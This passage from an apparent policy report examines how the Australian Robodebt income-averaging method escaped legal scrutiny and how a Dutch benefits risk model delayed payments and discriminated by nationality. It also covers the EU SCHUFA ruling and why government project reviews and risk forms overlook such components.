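On January 20 Social Services finally sent written objections, including its lawyers' view that the method did not comply with the law. On a conference call with Withnell two days later, Andrew Whitecross, a senior Social Services official, said that averaging could suggest a discrepancy but could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid in a given fortnight. By Whitecross's account, Withnell didn't dispute this. Withnell replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the extra information, and that leaving out the doubtful cases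 would make the $1.2 billion unachievable.

The rest of that afternoon shows most clearly how the objection got lost. At 3:38 p.m. a member of Ryman's team drafted a question for the department's lawyers, asking whether anything prevented them from applying averaged income in the new process. Twelve minutes later Ryman told her to hold it, because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they had. At 4:27 p.m. Withnell sent his superior, the deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, a revised description of the plan, from which he had deleted the references to smoothing and legislation. Campbell replied that evening that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'".

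Social Services saw the new draft the next day and insisted on a warning about the law, which Golightly agreed to add. She and Withnell also discussed the option of doing the work under existing arrangements at a higher cost, and she suggested keeping that "up our sleeve" as a contingency. Marise Payne, the minister for human services, spoke to Golightly on February 2 and wrote a question in her notes about what they could do without legislating.

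The finished brief went to Morrison on February 12 with four proposals for improving compliance. In it, officials told him Social Services had advised that the tax-data plan would need legislation. He signed the brief on February 20, agreeing that officials should develop a package and keep working on the policy and legal changes.

It is less clear whether the brief still disclosed averaging to him. According to the NACC, the word disappeared from the drafts in January. The Royal Commission concluded that the wording still contemplated averaging and acknowledged that it was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. Lecture slides in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* list the brief's contents, including the use of tax data as the main evidence and recipients' duty to correct it. An expert in welfare law could have used those details to work out what the brief left out.

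### One sentence replaces the method

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that Golightly told her around February 25 that Morrison wanted the plan to go ahead without new legislation. Wilson answered that the government would need legislation to change how it calculated income. Human Services had until March 2 to produce a costed proposal, a timetable that one of its managers called "unprecedented".

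On February 27 Withnell met Kimber and another Social Services official, Paul McBride. He told them that a revised plan would use better data and digital tools but would not use averaging to calculate debts. Withnell admitted this to both inquiries and McBride confirmed it, although Withnell's colleague at the meeting did not remember hearing it. After the meeting, Withnell had Ryman cut a passage explaining that the system would spread income evenly over the period of employment. The new text stated that the approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The checklist at the end again had a "no" for legislation.

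| Document | Averaging | Change to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Draft budget proposal, December 12, 2014 | Described as income smoothing | "No" on the checklist |
| Draft ministerial brief, January 15, 2015 | Described as income smoothing | Possibly needed |
| Revised description, January 22 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Brief that Morrison signed on February 20 | Not named | Needed, on Social Services' advice |
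| Revised budget proposal, February 27 | Replaced by a promise of no change | "No" on the checklist |
| Papers for the ministers' meeting, March 25 | Not mentioned | No warning |

Human Services still planned 866,857 interventions, and the expected gross savings fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the department had dropped averaging. The planned volume supports this view, because assessing income as before would have required nearly eleven times as many case reviews a year and enough staff to do them. A reviewer who hears that a project has given up a controversial method should check whether the savings estimate has changed too.

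Some officials at Social Services remained suspicious. Their lawyer had two days to assess the whole package, a timeframe he called "ridiculous", and on March 4 he advised that it would need at least some legislation. The next day, Kimber emailed Human Services that the proposal had to include this advice. A manager there acknowledged his email, but nobody changed the proposal.

The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, then reviewed the proposal and gave separate advice that the government needed no legislation to authorize the spending. Whether the government may fund a program is a different question from whether the program's method of calculating debts is legal. The NACC thought that officials may have confused the two, though Ryman testified that he had not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that budget proposals address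 each question separately.

### One proposal among fifty-one

The plan went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that decides budget spending, as part of a measure called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", one of 51 social services proposals. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had asked officials to reduce the measure to three pages plus the checklist. In the covering submission, the paragraph on the measure referred generally to fraud and overpayments and described a taskforce to pursue fraud in high-risk areas, but did not mention the tax matching.

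Ministers mostly worked from an even shorter document, the "Green Brief", in which the Department of Finance summarized each proposal, its cost and the views of the central departments. Morrison told NACC that the full submissions were available but that ministers concentrated on the summaries. The committee had been meeting for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and NACC accepted that the volume of material left ministers no time to go beyond the summaries.

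The committee approved the measure on March 25, 2015, even though Finance did not support it, according to an email McBride sent the day before. In the May budget, the government expected the whole package to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from the income matching, about two thirds if the $1.1 billion estimate was on the same basis.

The package made the proposal harder to scrutinize. Calling it a fraud measure drew attention to the taskforce, and the page limit left little space to describe the method of calculation. The package also made the legal advice less clear. Social Services' lawyer had assessed a bundle of strategies, so the department asked for a note that "some components" might need legislation, depending on their design. The day before the meeting, Social Services sent a list of the parts likely to need new law. These were side projects at an early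 stage, and Ryman took the list to mean that the income matching had been cleared.

Packaging Robodebt with other measures contributed to its approval but was not the main cause. Social Services had examined this component by itself in 2014 and rejected it. Its resistance weakened in March largely because Withnell had told its officials that income averaging had been dropped, and that false assurance could have worked just as well for a stand-alone proposal. A separate proposal would have made it more awkward to leave out how income would be matched, though, because there would have been little else to describe and readers would probably have asked.

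### Where the two inquiries disagree

The inquiries agree on most of the chronology but differ on what Morrison should have asked, how new income averaging was, and who deceived whom.

Holmes pressed Morrison on why he had not asked what became of the need for legislation. She pointed out that the issue had "vanished" between the brief he signed and the proposal, in evidence reproduced by the Australian blog North Coast Voices. He answered that he was satisfied the department had done its job. In a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026, Holmes concluded that he had failed in his responsibility to make sure that the plan was lawful and Cabinet was properly informed. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to Morrison, quotes both that passage and NACC's contrary view that he was entitled to rely on his officials and need not have realized that the proposal was misleading. Morrison welcomed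 NACC's findings and argued that ministers must be able to rely on departmental advice, in a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*.

NACC's position is reasonable for most of the 51 proposals, because no minister can audit them all, but it is weaker for Robodebt. Five weeks earlier, Morrison had signed a brief recording that the plan needed a change in the law, and he had agreed that officials should work on it. He needed only to ask what had happened to that work. But NACC was deciding whether he had been corrupt, and a failure to ask would not show that by itself.

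The disagreement about earlier averaging is partly about which parts of the practice were old. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, which Holmes rejected as untrue. NACC traced averaging back more than 30 years. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, cites NACC's findings as proof that his evidence was not untrue. But both inquiries describe the older practice in similar terms. Officers averaged income when they could not get fortnightly details, and NACC adds that they did so after a labor-intensive investigation. The new step was to use the average first and leave the investigation to the recipient. Human Services staff blurred this difference in 2015, when they defended the plan by saying they already averaged income as a last resort.

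Holmes found that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet, that Withnell had known this and done nothing to correct it, and that Campbell had been knowingly involved. NACC found that Campbell had not acted corruptly. It did find serious corrupt conduct by Withnell, but the finding was that he had intentionally misled the officials at Social Services. (Its other corruption finding, against Wilson, concerned the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.) Withnell himself said in evidence that he had always known the plan involved averaging. NACC did not refer him for prosecution, because his key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence left reasonable doubt about his involvement and state of mind.

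NACC places the decisive failure one step earlier, in the department that was supposed to check the law. It thought Ryman and a fellow manager may have honestly believed that the Act already allowed averaging. Holmes was less willing to accept such explanations. The lesson for reviewers is the same under either account. Social Services accepted a description of the method when it could have asked for a worked calculation for one person with irregular earnings, which would have exposed the averaging at once.

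### From approval to full launch

Work on a pilot began in April 2015. Staff asked Human Services' own income-test experts to approve the process, and the director in charge supported it as long as people had a chance to declare their income for each fortnight and averaging remained the last resort. That condition depended on people replying, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases would have gone to averaging by default.

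The pilot report, drafted in August, made clear that the process used averaging, but NACC found no sign that Human Services shared it with Social Services. That month the two departments discussed a plan to automate calculating debts, recovering them and even handling appeals. Human Services promised to walk McBride and Kimber through the project, but probably never did.

The government expanded the scheme before anyone had properly evaluated it. In December 2015 it added two more tax years, with expected savings of $1.3 billion over three years. Human Services had proposed this extension a month earlier, saying it would cover another 780,000 people and again stating that no law or policy needed to change. Around that time, Kimber asked Wilson whether Social Services should raise concerns with the new minister. Wilson recalled replying that the "Government wants to do it", and said she still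 believed averaging was not involved. In February 2016 Human Services sent a paper that described tax data as the primary evidence. NACC thought a careful reader would have recognized the averaging from that description, but neither Kimber nor Wilson acted on the paper.

Human Services opened the online system to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone in September. The Royal Commission later found that many problems were still unsolved by then. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Staff had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They had not tested the screens with users and planned to do so in 2017.

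## When a scoring tool counts as a decision: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Michigan and Australia, software could turn a mismatch in the records into a debt before anyone had judged the case. From April 2013, the Dutch benefits office instead used a learned risk model to pick claims for an employee to check and decide. Officials later told parliament that the model had made no automatic decisions about anyone's entitlement. This is literally true, but it omits how a high score affected a family before an employee opened the file.

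The office, called Toeslagen, was then part of the tax administration. It pays monthly advances toward costs such as rent and childcare, and settles the final amount later. In the childcare benefits scandal, it treated parents who had made small mistakes, or none, as fraudsters and reclaimed large sums from them. The cabinet offered its resignation over the affair. The risk model was one of several practices behind the scandal.

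### How the model picked claims

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, describes how staff built the model for rent and childcare benefit. They gave it a list of indicators and thousands of past claims that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. For each indicator, the model looked for a cutoff that separated the two groups. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometers from their childcare provider made more mistakes, a longer distance raised the score.

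Some indicators were technical. One was whether the rent was divisible by 10, probably because a round number suggested that the applicant hadn't copied it from the contract. Others concerned the applicant's income and age, and whether they had a partner, already owed the office money, or held Dutch nationality.

The model's weights kept changing because analysts regularly added newly reviewed claims and the model recalculated which indicators and cutoffs best predicted an error. The same claim could therefore score differently a month later. The model also used indicators in combination. For example, two people registered at an address could be a parent and a child or two adults with no child at home, and the second would be odd for someone claiming childcare benefit. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a follow-up letter of December 8, explains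 that this makes it impossible to say how much any one indicator added to a score. It also acknowledges that the model found correlations and that nobody had established causes beforehand.

Each month, before the payments went out, the model gave every draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. The office passed the highest-scoring claims to its staff, leaving out claims with no changes and those it had recently checked. It selected only as many claims as staff could handle, about 1,300 a month between 2014 and 2019. There was no fixed cutoff score, so a score that led to a check one month could fail to trigger one the next.

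The employee who received the case did not see the score or know what had triggered the check. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked for documents. Meanwhile, a new applicant received nothing for a month, sometimes several. People who already had the benefit kept the old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for.

Suppose a single mother receives €500 a month in childcare benefits and asks for €900 because she has found a full-time job. If checking her request takes three months, she has to pay the childcare provider the missing €1,200 herself, even if the employee then approves the full amount.

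The office checked first because correcting an overpayment early can keep it from growing into a large debt over the year.

### Testing the claim that nothing was automatic

Most decisions at the office were automatic. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the benefits system turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions each month and prepared the payments. The model determined whom the office removed from that process.

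In April 2022 the government published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the people staff checked because of the model with all recipients of the benefit. Staff carried out about 92,000 such checks on about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019.

| Average, 2015–2019 | Checked after a high score | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit: Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
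| Childcare benefit: has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Childcare benefit: applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Rent benefit: Dutch nationality | 69% | 93% |
| Rent benefit: household's yearly income | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Rent benefit: debt to the office | €4,450 | €947 |

For either benefit, these shares imply the office was about six times as likely to check a recipient without Dutch nationality as one with it. This ratio does not isolate the effect of nationality, since the same people may also have had low incomes or no partner. Part of the income gap has an innocent explanation, because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so are most at risk of having to repay a large amount.

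Nationality was itself an indicator, though. Staff had included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because they had seen more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy national ombudsman questioned it in 2013 and, after receiving an explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it no longer predicted much.

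The Dutch privacy regulator ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office had less intrusive options. It later fined the finance minister.

Another indicator measured how long ago a person had received their citizen service number. According to the office's own documentation, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Among people staff checked for childcare benefit, the median was 2 years, compared with 28 years for all recipients. A model that kept this indicator would still have contained information about nationality, even with the nationality field deleted.

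Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*, published in October 2021, accused the government of discrimination through the unregulated use of algorithms. The regulator's ruling and the 2022 figures support the charge of discrimination. "Unregulated" is less accurate, because data protection law applied but the office had not followed it. Its management adopted an impact assessment for the model in March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down.

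Outsiders can't check everything the government has said about the model. The Tweede Kamer inquiry lists postcode among the indicators, but the government's analysis states that no indicator revealed where a person lived. The inquiry also found that nobody had tested the indicators for validity, although the ministry described statistical tests in 2013. Both claims about testing may be right, because an indicator can predict which claims staff will correct without being valid evidence of fraud.

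Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), which summarizes a study by the consulting firm PwC, reports that staff lowered the benefit in more than two thirds of the cases they checked and raised it in nearly 6,000. These results may overstate how well the model worked, because some corrections came from missing paperwork rather than false claims. A fairer test would compare this figure with the correction rate among randomly chosen claims, some of which staff also reviewed.

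A December 2024 study by the benefits office, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, examined whether employees had treated people more harshly when the model selected them than when they were selected in other ways. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files, half from the model and half from two comparison groups. They found no sign of harsher treatment. Employees had even phoned people or their providers more often in the model's cases, in 140 of 1,200 files compared with 83 of 1,200 in the comparison groups.

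This finding covers only how employees handled cases with the same outcome. It doesn't show how often each group lost money, because the researchers picked equal numbers of files in which the office had stopped the benefit, cut it by a lot or a little, left it alone or raised it. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable, because staff had recently checked those people and wrote to ask for information in only 12 of 600 files. Both comparison groups consisted of people whom the office already considered high risk. Rick van Baaren and Peter van der Heijden, the professors who oversaw the study, cautioned that employees may have been unnecessarily harsh with everyone.

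If someone didn't provide all the requested information, the law required the office to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. In 100 childcare files where the office stopped the benefit after the model's selection, staff had written for information in 92, received no complete answer in 88 and sent a reminder in 6. In some work processes, the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. An employee had formally decided these cases, but an incomplete reply could be enough to end the benefit.

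Selection could also affect a person after the check was over. In 233 of 600 childcare files the model selected, the employee added a "treat differently" flag, which sent all the person's later changes to manual checking. Employees added the flag in 186 of 600 files in the comparison group. Staff seldom asked for new evidence as a result.

The official claim is true of entitlement, which employees decided, often in the applicant's favor. But it isn't true of the delay, because the score had already held up the payment by the time an employee saw the file.

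### Separating the model from the rest of the scandal

Several other practices caused much of the damage, and people could come into them without a high score.

| Practice | How a person came into it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A high score in a given month | Delay payment and lead to a demand for documents |
| Strict recovery law | Any manual check that found a gap | Cancel the whole benefit over a small shortfall |
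| Group fraud investigations, known as CAF | Usually by using a childcare provider under suspicion | Bring checks on all the parents involved |
| Fraud register (FSV) and supervision list | An employee recorded a suspicion | On the supervision list, send every later change to manual checking |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | A suspicion or, at times, simply a large debt | Rule out a personal payment plan |

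The strict reading of the law did the most to make the checks disastrous. Until October 2019, the office could reject a parent's whole claim if she had failed to pay a small part of her own share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 but underpaid her share by €100 could owe the full €10,000, however the office had chosen her file. If the rule had reclaimed only the €100, the model would still have discriminated and delayed payments, but far fewer people would have been ruined. The model and the rule caused the harm together, because the model determined who faced the rule.

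The label of intent or gross negligence shows how much damage a very simple rule can do. During some periods, any debt above a set amount triggered the label automatically. Of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected, 3,085 received the label, compared with 612 of 66,828 rent claims. People with the label could lose access to an affordable payment plan, and some fell below the subsistence level.

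Staff trained the first version of the model partly on cases from the fraud register's predecessor, and later added the results of checks on people from the supervision list. Employees' earlier suspicions therefore helped shape how the model found new suspects.

In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the group fraud investigations had not used the model. Four months later, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) corrected this. A screening team had added the model's scores to tips about fraud and could pass them on to investigators. The effect appears to have been small. PwC found only a handful of investigations in which the scores had played a part, including one that covered 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. The office also used the scores to propose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and it proposed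 56 addresses solely because of their scores. Colleagues occasionally requested scores too, but nobody kept a record of these requests, so the full extent of the scores' use is unknown.

About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected are also recognized victims of the scandal. The other selections may still have caused harm. Compensation is for parents who claimed childcare benefit, and over 70 percent of the selections concerned rent benefit.

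### How the model related to modernization

The model is too old to have come from the Broedkamer, or "incubator", the tax administration's data analytics program and the most obvious modernization program to connect it with. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), the Broedkamer began in 2014, a year after the model went into use. The administration outsourced the program to the consulting firm Accenture, and it developed five models, all for taxes rather than benefits. The administration's investment agenda, a broader modernization plan, dates from 2015.

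The Broedkamer had serious security problems, and in some cases staff had taken personal data outside the tax administration to work on it. But the ministry says its developers carried out privacy checks from the start and removed proxies (indicators that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic) before putting models into use. If that account is right, the formal program had better safeguards against discrimination than the model the benefits office built itself.

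The model is linked to modernization through an earlier IT replacement. The first benefits system couldn't cope with the number of changes people reported, and it sometimes kept paying benefits that the office had stopped. In 2007 the tax administration decided to replace it by January 2009. The new system, TVS, arrived in December 2011 with an online portal and a monthly cycle of draft decisions. The office had previously checked claims only after it began paying advances. Tweede Kamer investigators concluded that TVS let it check them earlier.

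The office began using that opening for the risk model sixteen months later. On April 21, 2013, a television program reported on benefits fraud by Bulgarians, and that spring the government listed the model among its measures against organized fraud. Staff developed, tested and launched the model quickly and left little documentation. The parliamentary inquiry could not reconstruct how the model came about, and the ministry doubts that anyone else could.

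"Packaged with IT upgrades" therefore describes this case poorly. The upgrade created a point at which software could hold back a payment, and the office added the risk model later, under political pressure. There is no sign that anyone approved the model as one line in a larger program, as Australian ministers did with Robodebt. In 2007, a reviewer of the replacement plan could have asked who would be allowed to hold back a draft decision, and on what grounds, but there was no risk model to assess yet.

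Financial incentives played a similar role in both countries. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that Dutch agencies facing budget cuts made "business cases" that used expected recoveries to justify looking for more fraud, even where there was none.

In November 2019 the office stopped running the model because it had moved its checking staff to a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

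### The RAM spreadsheets

The tax administration had a separate tool called RAM (risk analysis model), which let employees extract lists of people into spreadsheets. The consulting firm KPMG found 14 spreadsheets that employees had compiled using nationality, and others compiled using postcodes. The administration then investigated whether these lists had harmed anyone and reported the results in January 2026 in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

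Ten of the nationality lists covered people with ties to Bulgaria, and two covered Romanians and their vehicles. The last two, of Afghans and Albanians, were apparently made only to test the tool. The 14 lists contained 57,304 people. The administration had departed from what 3,751 of them reported on their income tax returns, and it found an ordinary tax reason for selecting all but 13 of those returns. It also examined 51 postcode lists with about 1.12 million people. In a sample of 467 people from the 20 lists that raised the most questions, it found an objective reason every time.

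The ministry concluded that the lists had probably not led to unequal treatment in the selection of tax returns, though it could not be certain because records were missing. It saw no grounds for compensation.

The privacy regulator objected that the investigation covered less than 0.25 percent of the selections made in RAM, too few to be representative. It also thought the administration had defined discrimination too narrowly by looking only for financial harm. In the regulator's view, putting people on a list or asking them extra questions because of their origin is already discrimination if there is no objective justification. The junior minister replied that a broader study was no longer feasible because so many records were gone. A later search of shared folders found about 5,900 more RAM spreadsheets, but the administration had not yet decided whether to investigate them.

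The regulator has the better argument about what counts as harm. The ministry's method would miss most of the benefits model's effect on a person with a correct claim, who would wait for months and send in her payslips but eventually receive the full amount.

### A test for reviewers

A score counts as a decision if it delays payment, sets the burden of proof, or is rarely overruled. Reviewers can check each condition against records, which makes this test more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop".

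| Question | What to ask for | The Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a high score delay money or a service? | Waiting times with and without a high score | Yes, by one month to several for new claims |
| Does it decide who has to prove something? | The letters that follow a high score, and what happens if nobody answers | Yes, and an incomplete answer could end the benefit |
| Do employees rarely overrule it? | How often they dismiss a flag, and how often a flag proves wrong | No clear sign, as roughly a third of checks did not lower the benefit |

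If employees dismiss 3 percent of flags, the score may be excellent or the employees may be deferring to it. A reviewer can tell which only by having someone judge a sample of the same cases from scratch, without knowing that they were flagged. Hiding the score from employees, as the Dutch office did, helps a little, but an employee who sees only suspicious cases will probably guess that they were flagged.

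Under this test, a random check also counts as a decision, because it delays payment and requires people to submit documents. That breadth is reasonable, since calling a check a decision only means that somebody has to examine it as a high-stakes component. Random checks would probably pass that examination more easily because they don't single out poor people or foreigners.

The same scoring software can be a decision-support tool or a decision, depending on how an agency uses it. In the invented benefits agency's program, a fraud score ranks claims for investigation. The score is a decision-support tool if the agency keeps paying while investigators look for evidence and they regularly clear people, but it is a decision if the agency freezes each flagged claim until the person proves their innocence. Continuing to pay will leave some people with larger debts, which the agency would have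 to weigh against the harm of making people wait.

### The SCHUFA ruling

European law has moved in the same direction. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years, a company that only produced scores could say that somebody else made the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

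The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

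The judges also said the opposite reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it didn't make the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Such scoring is now prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person gives explicit consent. If the scoring relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

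The ruling depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about banks' behavior. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* adds that the Court did not presume that banks generally follow the score, so national courts must examine this case by case. A lender that could show it often approves people with low scores would have a defense.

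Regulators have begun to apply the ruling. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian data protection authority decided against the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. Hamburg's authority also applied the ruling to the financial sector that year.

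It is uncertain whether the Dutch risk model would have met the Court's standard. A high risk score led to a lower benefit less consistently than a poor SCHUFA score led to a refused loan, which almost always followed. But the Dutch score fully determined who had to wait for payment, so a court would have to rule on whether losing several months of childcare money affects a person as significantly as being refused a loan.

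## Why ordinary project reviews miss these components

Reviewers can run these checks only on components they are shown. Large government projects already go through gateway reviews, and officials fill in risk forms that help determine how thorough those reviews will be. But governments created these reviews to control delays and overspending, so they can miss an automatic debt letter or a score that freezes payments. Tweede Kamer (2022), the explanatory memorandum for a Dutch law on IT reviews, begins with reports in 2007 that government projects with a large IT component took too long and often cost many times the estimate. The law made the Advisory Council on IT Assessment (AcICT) permanent. The council traces its origin to a parliamentary committee's conclusion that badly managed projects had wasted taxpayers' money.

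Australian reviews have a similar aim. The Australian Department of Finance's *Gateway Reviews Process* says their purpose is to help agencies deliver major projects successfully. The New South Wales Treasury's *NSW Gateway Policy* (2022) says that gateway is not "an audit, approval or an endorsement process". A gateway team can therefore do its job well even when the system it helps an agency launch on time is harmful.

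### What the risk forms cover

Australian officials complete a risk form before ministers consider a large spending proposal. The Department of Finance's *Completing the Risk Potential Assessment Tool* lists the form's 21 questions. Seven concern strategic context, such as government priority, cost and legal risk. The other 14 concern implementation complexity, such as staffing, procurement and construction.

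One of the 21 does cover harm from a project that works as designed. Officials must rate the effect on citizens, and the guidance tells them to consider what happens if the government delivers the proposal fully, partially or not at all. But the scale measures only the size of the effect, so a pension increase and a mass debt campaign could get the same rating. The guidance recommends an explanation of about 250 characters. It then asks officials to mitigate the top five risks, but only risks in implementation, "assuming the proposal proceeds". For example, an official could write that the plan will reach 800,000 people and propose a larger call center as mitigation.

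Robodebt would probably look risky on this form because it involved 866,857 planned interventions and its expected savings of $1.1 billion fall in the top band for financial benefit. The Department of Finance might then have recommended a gateway review, which would have examined whether Human Services could carry out that many interventions.

The two tables in the UK government's *Risk Potential Assessment (RPA)* have no row for harm done by a project that succeeds. In the first, the senior responsible owner rates the impact "should the initiative fail to deliver its objectives to time, cost or quality", covering politics, the public, money, operations and dependencies on other projects. The public impact rating rises with media attention, pressure groups and contentious change. The second table covers complexity.

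Wrong debts count as a quality failure only if the project's objectives include accuracy. If the objective is to recover money, a scheme that collects false debts meets it. On the form, the scheme's collapse then counts as the bad outcome, even though it would benefit a person about to receive a false debt.

The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Risk Potential Assessment* also rates the impact of missing time, cost or quality targets. It adds a row called "Social License", which covers whether a failure would make stakeholders lose trust in the project or stop believing that such initiatives are right. Projects with a medium or high overall rating need a separate workstream on social license. A good workstream might involve claimants' groups, but the row measures lost trust, and people who pay a false debt without realizing it is false may not lose any.

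The Dutch council's guidance goes furthest. Under the *Toetskader* (2021) from Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (AcICT), reviewers judge whether a project has a clear purpose and is likely to achieve it. One point under the business case is that the agency should have studied how algorithms and automated decisions affect citizens, for example whether outsiders can check them. But the points are guiding principles, and reviewers decide how much weight to give each.

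The same guidance could also work against the people a project harms. It tells projects to identify everyone with a stake, including civil society groups, and to give those who want the project to fail as little influence as possible. This makes sense for a rival department, but it would also apply to a claimants' union fighting a debt scheme. Elsewhere, the guidance does call for room for dissent and a fresh outside view.

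### Cost thresholds

A component may never reach any of these forms, because most of the reviews apply only once costs reach a set amount. The Australian Department of Finance's *Risk Potential Assessment Tool (RMG 107)* requires the form for proposals with financial implications of $30 million or more. The table applies the Australian and Dutch thresholds to the invented benefits agency, treating its budget as being in each country's currency.

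| Check | Threshold | Debt letters alone (1 million) | Whole program (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian risk form | $30 million in financial implications | Only if the 60 million in recoveries counts | Yes |
| Australian gateway review | High risk, and $30 million for a project (including at least $10 million of IT, if it is an IT project) or over $50 million for a program | No | Possibly |
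| Registration with the Dutch council | More than €5 million for IT | No | Yes |

Cost is a poor measure of harm to people, since a rule that sends letters costs almost nothing to write. But the table is also evidence against blaming bundling, because the debt letters would escape most of these checks on their own. Inside the program, they are at least part of something a reviewer will examine. An agency that split them off without any other safeguard could reduce scrutiny.

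In Australia, if several proposals with one policy objective go to Cabinet in a single submission, the department must complete an extra risk form for the whole submission. This is only a partial safeguard because it doesn't separate the parts of a single proposal. Robodebt, for example, was one part of a proposal about welfare integrity.

Timing can weaken the review too. If an Australian proposal also goes through the approval process for IT investments, the first two Gateway reviews are optional. The reviews then begin after the government has approved the proposal, and they focus on implementation.

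### Limited attention

Some projects cross the threshold and still get no review. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026) reports that the council received 42 requests that year and turned down 24, some of which may have been left over from earlier years. The council says it lacks the capacity to examine every project above €5 million, so it chooses by budget, effect on society, warning signs and how much others could learn from the project.

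A small budget doesn't rule a project out. In 2025 the council examined a €7 million replacement for the software that calculates election results. It turned down other projects, including "Wia Fastlane Verbeteren", an improvement to a fast lane for disability benefits. Nobody can tell from the name whether that project decides anything about a claimant, so a list of titles is a weak basis for choosing which projects to review.

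Ministers have even less time. NACC describes six to eight weeks of near-constant committee meetings before the 2015 Australian budget, with the social services portfolio alone bringing 51 proposals. If ten portfolios had each brought that many, and ministers had met for four to six hours a day, five days a week, they would have had 14 to 28 minutes per proposal. The real figure depends on how many portfolios there were and how ministers divided their time, but half an hour is too short to check a method of calculating debts and decide whether to fund it.

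Most of the evidence about how the committee worked comes from Scott Morrison, who had an interest in showing that ministers could not read everything, though no witness contradicted him. His account makes it plausible that ministers overlooked the method, but it can't show that they would have caught it with more time.

Legislatures can also bundle a harsh change into a large savings bill. Australia's Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act 2016 repealed the six-year limit on suing people for social security debts. The Royal Commission later recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors. One example doesn't measure the effect of bundling. Measuring it would require comparing similar provisions that went through parliament separately and in packages, while accounting for how governments choose what to bundle. They may bundle provisions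 they expect to be unpopular more often, and a simple comparison would then confuse the effect of the package with the effect of its contents.

### Savings that the budget already counts

Robodebt shows how people can use a savings forecast to resist scrutiny. Mark Withnell answered a legal objection to averaging partly by pointing to the $1.2 billion in expected savings.

Standard project practice can add to this pressure. Under the Dutch guidance, the person responsible for a project's benefits should have a clear personal or organizational interest in achieving them, perhaps through a management agreement. This stops people from promising savings from a new payroll system and then forgetting about them, but in debt recovery it gives a collection target to the manager best placed to notice that the debts are wrong. Projects with very large expected savings also get a higher impact rating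 on the UK form, which could lead reviewers to check more closely whether the savings will arrive.

A forecast can also help a reviewer. Robodebt's estimate, which barely changed, could have done so. The Royal Commission recommended that officials document the assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the Department of Finance to test.

### The "technical change" label

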